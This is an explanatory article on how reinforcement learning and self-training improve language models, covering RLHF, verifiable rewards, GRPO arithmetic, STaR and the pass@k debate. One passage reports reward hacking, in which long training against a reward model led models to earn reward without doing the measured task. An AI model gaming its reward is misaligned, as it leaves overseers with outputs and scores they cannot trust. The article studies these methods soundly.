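# How far reinforcement learning and self-training can take models that improve themselves

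## The parts of a training loop and who supplies them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these by training the model to predict an enormous body of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. All training after that first run is called post-training. In reinforcement learning, one branch of post-training, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

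Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible output for any prompt. The base model is the same model before reinforcement learning. An attempt (often called a "rollout" in papers) is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and its reward is the numerical score it receives.

### Five parts

A training loop of this kind has five parts: a set of problems, a policy that attempts them, a verifier that judges the attempts, an update rule that turns those judgments into changes to the weights, and a decision about whether to keep the new model or go back to an earlier copy. The verifier, which judges whether an attempt is correct or how good it is, can be an answer key, a test suite, a second model or a person. The decision to keep or discard the new model is easy to forget because someone makes it outside the algorithm.

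The policy always generates the attempts, and people wrote the update rule in all the cases below. The methods differ in where the problems, the verifier and the decision about what to keep come from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply nearly everything else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 others. A separate network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and its prediction served as the reward. The reinforcement learning then ran without human labels on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, so human judgment entered this stage through the reward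 model. At the end, contractors rated outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check against ground truth, meaning correct answers or tests that someone established independently of the model being trained. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models. Its developers gathered roughly 30,000 prompts with ground-truth labels, consisting of mathematics problems from two existing collections and instructions with constraints that a short program can check. A correct attempt earned 10 points and an incorrect one 0. When the developers added a reward model's score to these points, the results became noisier.

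*Tulu 3* describes unusually clearly how its developers chose which version of the model to keep. They tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and picked the version with the best overall results on the MATH and IFEval benchmarks. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other tests, so the developers had to choose based on what they wanted the model to do.

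*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took RLVR much further. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero straight from its base model, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The reward depended on the format of the response and on whether the final answer was correct or, for programming problems, whether the code passed predefined test cases. Average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People still supplied the questions, the answers and the test cases.

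Self-training means training a model on labels, judgments or data that it produced itself. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions without answers. Each model answered, then judged its own answer in response to a second prompt, and that judgment became the reward. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 31.23% to 37.09%. The models had only 80 million to 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems. The researchers still supplied the questions, and they needed correct answers to measure the change in accuracy. In other methods, the model supplies the problems too, through self-play, in which copies or roles of one model create challenges for each other.

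| Part | RLHF (InstructGPT) | RLVR (*Tulu 3*, *DeepSeek-R1*) | Self-training (Pang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Customers and contractors | Developers, with answers or tests attached | Researchers, without answers |
| Attempts | The policy | The policy | The policy |
| Verifier | A reward model trained on human rankings | An answer key, a test suite or a checking program | The model itself |
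| Update | An algorithm that people chose | An algorithm that people chose | An algorithm that people chose |
| Decision to keep | Developers, from contractors' ratings | Developers, from benchmark scores | Researchers, from benchmark scores |

The bottom row hardly changes, and that seems to hold well beyond these examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and sorted them partly by who validates each improvement. In the first category, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the training while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fell into the second category. The survey covers published research, so it can't show how far the large laboratories have gone in private.

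### One update step in numbers

The update rule in most current RLVR work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trained InstructGPT and the *Tulu 3* models. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and it compares each actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network, samples a group of attempts at the same problem, and uses their average reward in place of the prediction.

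For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of attempt $i$ (the "advantage" in the papers) is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

1. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
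3. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
4. Each wrong attempt scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

(Some software divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the variance, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing important hangs on this.)

The update then makes the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a muddled step that happened to do no harm in a correct attempt also gets +1.73.

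Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes. First, the algorithm divides an output's new probability by its old one, and it gives no further credit for moving this ratio in the rewarded direction once the ratio leaves a set range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, making a correct attempt more than 20% more probable earns no further credit. Second, the algorithm penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

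Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more:

| Correct out of 8 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The top row matters most for the rest of the subject. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every score is then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed, but this matters less because the policy could already solve the problem, whereas the problems on which all eight fail would have been the most worth learning.

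Bigger groups help up to a point. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no correct attempts 92% of the time, a group of 16 (the size for R1-Zero) 85% of the time, and a group of 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*) 53% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because GRPO scores each attempt only by comparison with the others in its group.

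GRPO works with rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, while *DeepSeek-R1* used an answer key for its mathematics training. A model's grades for its own work would fit into the same formula, but the formula has no check for whether those grades are correct.

### Filtered self-training: STaR

In an earlier and simpler self-improvement loop, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a dataset of questions with known answers and a few worked examples (ten in the main experiments). They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer to each question, and kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the model on this reasoning, used the improved model to write new solutions, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model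 to avoid overfitting.

This worked well for its time with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After training, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger. Its accuracy on two-digit sums began below 1%, and after 16 rounds it reached 89.5% overall on sums of up to five digits.

STaR is closely related to the reinforcement learning described above. Keeping correct solutions and discarding the others amounts to a reward of 1 or 0, and Zelikman and colleagues show that their procedure approximates a standard reinforcement learning objective. But given the eight attempts from the worked step, a filter like STaR's would train only on the two correct ones, while GRPO would also make the six incorrect ones less likely.

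The loop also stalls for the same reason. A question that the model never gets right contributes nothing, so improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model is told that the answer is "grocery cart", it can work backwards to a justification. The researchers then removed the hint from the training example, as though the model had found the answer without help.

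STaR therefore needs its answer key twice, once to filter the model's reasoning and once to write the hints. The paper's abstract describes the method as letting a model improve itself by learning from its own reasoning. That is fair in that the model writes the reasoning, but the answer key, which comes from outside the model, determines which reasoning it learns from. The filter is also coarse because it checks only the final answer, and a pure guess on a five-option test passes one time in five.

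### The claim that basic reinforcement learning is not enough

Some people claim that basic reinforcement learning, meaning a pass-or-fail reward on problems that people supply, is not enough for autonomous improvement. R1-Zero's jump on AIME could suggest instead that a model needs only more of the same training to keep getting better. The claim that basic reinforcement learning is not enough can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

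One meaning is that the training adds no new abilities and only makes the policy more reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* made an early version of this argument. It reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer across several attempts, but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The gain therefore seemed to come from promoting correct answers already within the model's range "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The paper also gave a reason to doubt that this holds generally, since the training used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a plain sampling method. R1-Zero's gain doesn't show whether training added new abilities, because its 77.9% is accuracy at a single attempt, which would also rise if the policy had only become more reliable.

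Another meaning is that each attempt teaches too little. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. A single verdict at the end of a long solution doesn't show which steps deserved credit, and a group with no correct attempt gives no useful signal. Both points concern efficiency, so even if they are right, a developer with enough time and computing power might still reach the performance they wanted, at least on problems the policy sometimes solves.

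The remaining meaning is that the loop depends on human-made problems and checks. *DeepSeek-R1* comes close to conceding this, even as it argues that the method is powerful. Its developers wrote that the key to unlocking a model's reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. Given a verifier, they expected reinforcement learning to take machines past people. Where they had no reliable verifier, as in writing, they fell back on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They had found that long training against a reward model tends to lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in their survey, with demonstrated self-improvement strongest where the checks are formal and weakest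 where the model relies on its own assessment.

Keeping these separate is useful because a fix for one can leave another unchanged, as in Shi and colleagues' own method. When the policy can't solve a problem, they give a copy of the policy the correct answer, have it produce reasoning that fits, and train the policy towards what the better-informed copy would have written. This gives the policy feedback on every token and helps it learn from problems it always fails. The method descends from the hints in STaR. It wastes fewer attempts but doesn't reduce dependence on people, since it uses the answer key even more heavily than GRPO does.

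Conversely, a model that writes and grades its own problems would remove people from two parts of the loop, but it might only become consistent at what it could already do. An experiment therefore has to measure both how autonomous the training is and how far it extends the model's abilities.

### One better model, or better and better improvers

"Self-improvement" also covers two outcomes of very different importance. Training may produce one improved model, or it may start recursive improvement, in which each version is better than the last at producing the next.

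The second idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea's later history. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with distinguishing recursive self-improvement, which expands a system's capacity to improve, from ordinary optimisation, which only raises its performance on tasks.

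The criterion for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes similar distinctions. A model improves locally when it corrects its draft within one conversation, and adapts lastingly when it carries an update into later work. Improvement becomes recursive when the procedures for producing, testing or accepting future updates themselves change.

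By this standard, R1-Zero is one improved model. It became far better at competition mathematics, but it did not use its new skill to write the questions, mark the answers or revise the update rule. STaR is harder to classify because each round's model writes the training data for the next, so in a loose sense one improvement does feed into the following one. But the questions, the answer key and the procedure stay fixed, and accuracy levels off, so the process seems to be approaching a limit rather than accelerating.

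Writers disagree about how much has to change before self-improvement counts as recursive. For Chen and colleagues, open-ended recursive self-improvement requires the system to modify its own criteria for improvement, with no fixed external anchor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires only that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. It also points out that the process need not consist of one program rewriting itself. A research organisation made up of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers could improve recursively as a whole, with people still doing part of the work. On this looser definition, a loop might have either recursion or autonomy without the other.

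The criterion also implies that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence of recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* observes that the agent that performs best today is not necessarily the one that would produce the strongest successors. A direct test would have the old and new versions each train a successor with the same computing budget, then compare the successors on problems that neither helped choose.

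## Whether reinforcement learning on checked answers adds new abilities

Single-attempt accuracy can rise without the model gaining any new ability, so researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

### Pass@k

The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

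$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Researchers sample $n$ attempts (with $n$ at least as large as $k$), count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct attempt. If two of ten attempts are correct and $k$ is 5, then 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula instead would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

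Published curves often extend to $k = n$, where the estimate for each problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This makes the estimate noisy for rarely solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 250 attempts on average will solve it at least once in only about 64% of batches of 256, so two runs of the same model will produce slightly different lists of "solvable" problems.

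In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts allowed | Base model, average | Trained policy, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model outperforms the base model when each gets up to six attempts per problem, but the base model does better with seven or more. Training nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy, but the model also lost the ability to solve half the test problems.

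The 0 for problem B is a simplification, because a language model gives every possible output at least a tiny probability. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that standard training of this kind can't reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero, but that the narrowing that matters in practice comes from sampling only finitely many attempts. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would solve every problem, so a claim about "new" abilities only makes sense relative to some realistic number of attempts.

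### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared open base models, mainly Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with RLVR versions that other groups had released. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23, another competition set. They also tested programming and questions about images.

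The trained models scored higher than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points at one attempt eventually disappeared as $k$ increased. The pattern was the same on programming and image tasks.

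On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained policy solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained policy solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained policies' reasoning already existed in the base models. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained policy's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation, or fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a more informative comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every value of $k$. A small model can therefore gain at high $k$ when it gets information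 from outside, so the measure itself doesn't explain why RLVR produced no such gain.

The conclusion contains two claims, that RLVR adds nothing at high $k$ and that it takes something away. The evidence for the second is more mixed. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested on 821 held-out competition problems. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The six trained policies scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them were level with the base model or slightly above it. The loss grew as they trained for longer with GRPO:

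| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose by 16 points, while held-out accuracy rose by only three and held-out pass@256 fell by more than four. Overfitting to a training set of just 2,000 problems seems to be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

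### How training loses rare solutions

Problem B in the example shows how the loss can happen. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. Updates from other problems still change the weights that all the problems share, while no update reinforces the rare solution to B.

Training also shifts probability among the possible answers to a single problem. Their probabilities add up to one, so making some answers more probable takes probability from the rest, including correct answers that the policy didn't sample. *BroRL* (2025) isolates the effect of unsampled answers and shows that it can lower the total probability of answering correctly. The effect shrinks as the number of attempts per problem in training grows, and in a simulation a large enough number eliminated the drops. Yue and colleagues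 found a hint of this in a real model, where raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k. However, the base model still scored higher at large k, and that training run stopped before single-attempt accuracy had levelled off.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the effect of training depends on whether the policy's most common answer is correct. Training makes the policy more reliable on problems where it is, but can eliminate correct answers on problems where a wrong answer is more common. The paper tests a modified form of training that protects the second group of problems. Most of the modified method's advantage came from staying able to solve problems that the base model could already solve. Those experiments covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

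One paper argues that the trade is unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) writes the change in average pass@k as

$$\Delta_k = -k\int_0^1 (1-p)^{k-1}\,G(p)\,dp$$

Here $G(p)$ is the increase, after training, in the share of problems whose success probability is at most $p$. The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is close to zero for large $k$ unless $p$ is very small, so at large $k$ the hardest problems decide the result. For the two-problem test, the formula reduces to

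$$\Delta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.7^k - 0.1^k\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^k\right)$$

The first part is the gain on problem A. It is 30 points at one attempt and soon disappears as the number of attempts increases, because the base model also solves A within a few tries. The second part is the loss on problem B, which is 1 point at one attempt and grows towards 50 with more attempts.

The paper then proves that the base model overtakes any policy whose single-attempt accuracy has improved, if $k$ is large enough, and concludes that "reinforcement cannot widen the pass@k frontier". But the proof assumes that training lowers the success rate on some problem and that this loss falls on the hardest problem. The theorem doesn't apply to a training run that raises the success rate on the hardest problems or leaves it unchanged. It therefore explains the crossovers that researchers have seen,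 but doesn't show that every training run must produce one.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) takes a similar view after examining which crossovers are statistically sound. It treats a crossover as evidence of how training moved probability between problems, rather than as an absolute ceiling set by the base model. In support, it cites work in which more detailed rewards recovered rare behaviours that pass-or-fail rewards had failed to strengthen.

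### Ability or lucky guessing

A model can give the correct final answer without solving the problem. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. A base model can guess far better than that because it can rule out most numbers as implausible, so some of its success at high $k$ could be luck.

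Yue and colleagues anticipated this and themselves read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the grade-school set, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained policy also had 25 and gave a sound solution to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could guess. The base model then gave a sound solution to five of six hard problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained policy to four of six. These checks show that the base model's rare successes sometimes come from sound reasoning, but six problems are too few to estimate how often.

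Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

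With ordinary pass@k, they saw the same crossover as Yue and colleagues. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained policy stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 sets, the difference was much less visible because the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained policy showed no improvement, possibly because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

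Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time, and one attempt in five is sound. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large GRPO group, sound attempts receive an average score of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument is correct, but it applies to sound reasoning that the policy already produces in a fifth of its attempts. Making that reasoning more common is still sharpening, which means moving probability towards answers that the model already favoured. The reward also leaves some bad reasoning in place. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost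 every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

How far this overturns the earlier result depends on the judge, which was itself a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and might favor solutions written in the thorough style that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Guessing also can't explain the crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. The evidence from programming is mixed, however. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AceReason-Nemotron that found improved pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

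The results on competition mathematics suggest that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of base models on hard problems with short answers, but they don't show that RLVR taught these models a method they could never have produced without it.

### Longer training, and help from a teacher

Another reply is that the critics stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and had ended before the policy had really begun to explore. They trained for longer and on several domains. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the range of solvable problems kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike the training problems, but reached a plateau on others. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reported losses in pass@k. The survey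 suggests that the gains may arise because early training exploits solutions that are already common, while long training can eventually raise the probability of rare ones.

This seems to conflict with the table of training steps above, in which longer training made pass@256 worse. But the two experiments differed in more than length. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems from a single domain and removed the penalty for drifting from the base model, so it's plausible that long training helps with broad data and hurts with narrow data. Their test of the penalty doesn't support a simple explanation based on drift, because restoring a small penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and gave a much lower pass@128.

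The largest reported gain at high $k$ comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They started from the fact that a problem on which every attempt fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from, and they repeated three stages three times:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
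2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts or doesn't solve at all, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions.
3. Ordinary GRPO training follows, on a range of problems that is hard but still contains enough solvable ones to give a signal.

They applied this curriculum to five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. Counting each problem once per model, the starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of those. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, about 38 of them must be problems that the starting models had solved.

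Results for ordinary RLVR varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1's pass@256 fell 18.2 points on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B's rose 24.4 points on AIME 2025, slightly more than the same model gained from the curriculum. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that ordinary RLVR can never raise pass@256.

Some of the starting scores are strangely low, which is a reason to be careful with these numbers. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500, though Wen and colleagues found it good enough to judge solutions to AIME problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500, against 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on answer length or a strict answer format, may have kept the models from showing abilities they already had, and part of the gain could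 come from learning to work within it. The paper's tables also give conflicting values for some single-attempt scores. For one model on MATH500 after the curriculum, one table gives 63.9% and another 46.1%.

The teacher matters more for the question of self-improvement. Cai and colleagues did not report a run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions raises the whole curve. The curriculum may show that a model needs very little of this help, since it uses a few dozen worked solutions per round, far fewer than ordinary distillation. But it doesn't show that a policy can find those solutions by itself.

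### Agents that use tools

Most of this work concerns a model that writes one answer and stops. An agent that can search or run programs gets new information while it works, which might make reinforcement learning more useful. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with limits on the number of attempts and on the number of rounds of tool use in each attempt. The second limit matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so one search per attempt is not enough, however many attempts it gets.

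Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same 200 questions, one through GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and the other by imitating expert solutions. Each model then had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. There were 100 test questions of each type. Mathematics problems, which weren't in the training and came without a search tool, served as a control.

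| Test questions | Starting model solved | After GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

On the chained questions, the usual pattern was reversed. The starting model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), the two were level at around four attempts, and the GRPO policy's lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does expand what an agent can do when a task requires chained steps.

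The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Only six chained questions changed status, five for the better and one for the worse. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Six problems also changed status in the mathematics control, which gives a sense of the noise. Questions requiring independent searches showed the same result as chained ones, five gained and one lost, so nothing here ties the gain to chaining. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, a split that chance would produce about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and 200 training questions. The contrast with imitation is somewhat firmer. The GRPO policy and the imitating model differed on ten chained questions, and the GRPO policy solved nine of them.

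Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain is also more modest than their headline. They say that GRPO shifted probability among search strategies the starting model already had, and that the gain came mostly from better use of search results. Training didn't teach the agent to chain more searches, as both models stopped benefiting after two rounds of searching. The five "new" questions are therefore ones the starting model solved too rarely to succeed in 64 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.

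Other work on tools seldom reports pass@k, so it is hard to use as evidence here. For example, Shi and colleagues tested their answer-hint method on tool use and reached 68.2% against 67.6% for GRPO after ten hours of training. These figures are averages over 16 attempts, so they can't show whether either policy solved anything new.

### Whether it matters that a model could succeed in 256 attempts

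A solution that appears in 2% of attempts is of little use to someone who asks a question once. They would need about 50 attempts on average to get it, and they would also have to recognise it. Taking the most common answer wouldn't help, since the correct one is rare. For this user, a model that improves from 2% to 90% has in practice gained a new ability, even if a researcher would call it sharpening.

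If a reliable automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt, however, the base model in the example solves problem B 99.4% of the time with 256 attempts, while the trained policy never solves it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that rarely solved problems matter mainly because extra attempts and searching help there, whereas the first attempt at an easy problem is usually right.

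Rare successes also matter for further training. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, some groups of attempts will still include a correct one, which GRPO can reinforce. Once the success rate is effectively zero, a pass-or-fail reward can't raise it without a hint or a teacher. A model that keeps training on its own attempts could therefore lose the rare successes it needs for later progress while its overall accuracy is still rising.

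The distinction between reliability and ability is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which must go right, and the policy can't repair a mistake. At 70% reliability per step, it completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 98%, it succeeds about two times out of three. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore let the policy usually complete a task it had almost always failed. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix errors, so the difference would usually be smaller, but results on short mathematics problems may still understate the value of greater reliability.

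### What frontier scores can show

Most studies of RLVR have used models with no more than 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive to run, as Wen and colleagues noted in 2025. Meanwhile, the largest commercial models' scores have risen sharply, for example on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly account for such a large difference.

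The Tier 4 scores don't refute Yue and colleagues, whose claim compares a policy with its own base model. The scores compare different models that companies built more than a year apart. In that time a developer could have changed the base model, its training data, the reinforcement learning, the tools available to the model and the computation it spends on each problem. The companies haven't published their training recipes, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the gain. Crediting reinforcement learning would require the pass@k of GPT-6 Astra's own base model on the same problems, with enough attempts to see whether the curves cross.

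Successive models could keep improving even if each round of reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do. A developer could train a policy, collect its best solutions, and include them in the training data for the next base model. Distillation raised the entire pass@k curve in Yue and colleagues' tests, so the next round could start from a stronger base model, though that model would still limit what the round could achieve. Developers haven't disclosed how much of the recent progress came from this process, or how many of the problems and answers in these training runs still came from people.

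## How much a pass-or-fail reward teaches and how to learn more from each attempt

A policy can write tens of thousands of tokens on a problem and receive only a pass or fail in return. Some researchers argue that this alone makes reinforcement learning a slow way to teach a model anything new, no matter who supplies the problems and answers. They argue that the reward contains little information and doesn't identify which steps of the attempt led to the result.

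### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, and a more predictable answer carries less. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, one pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

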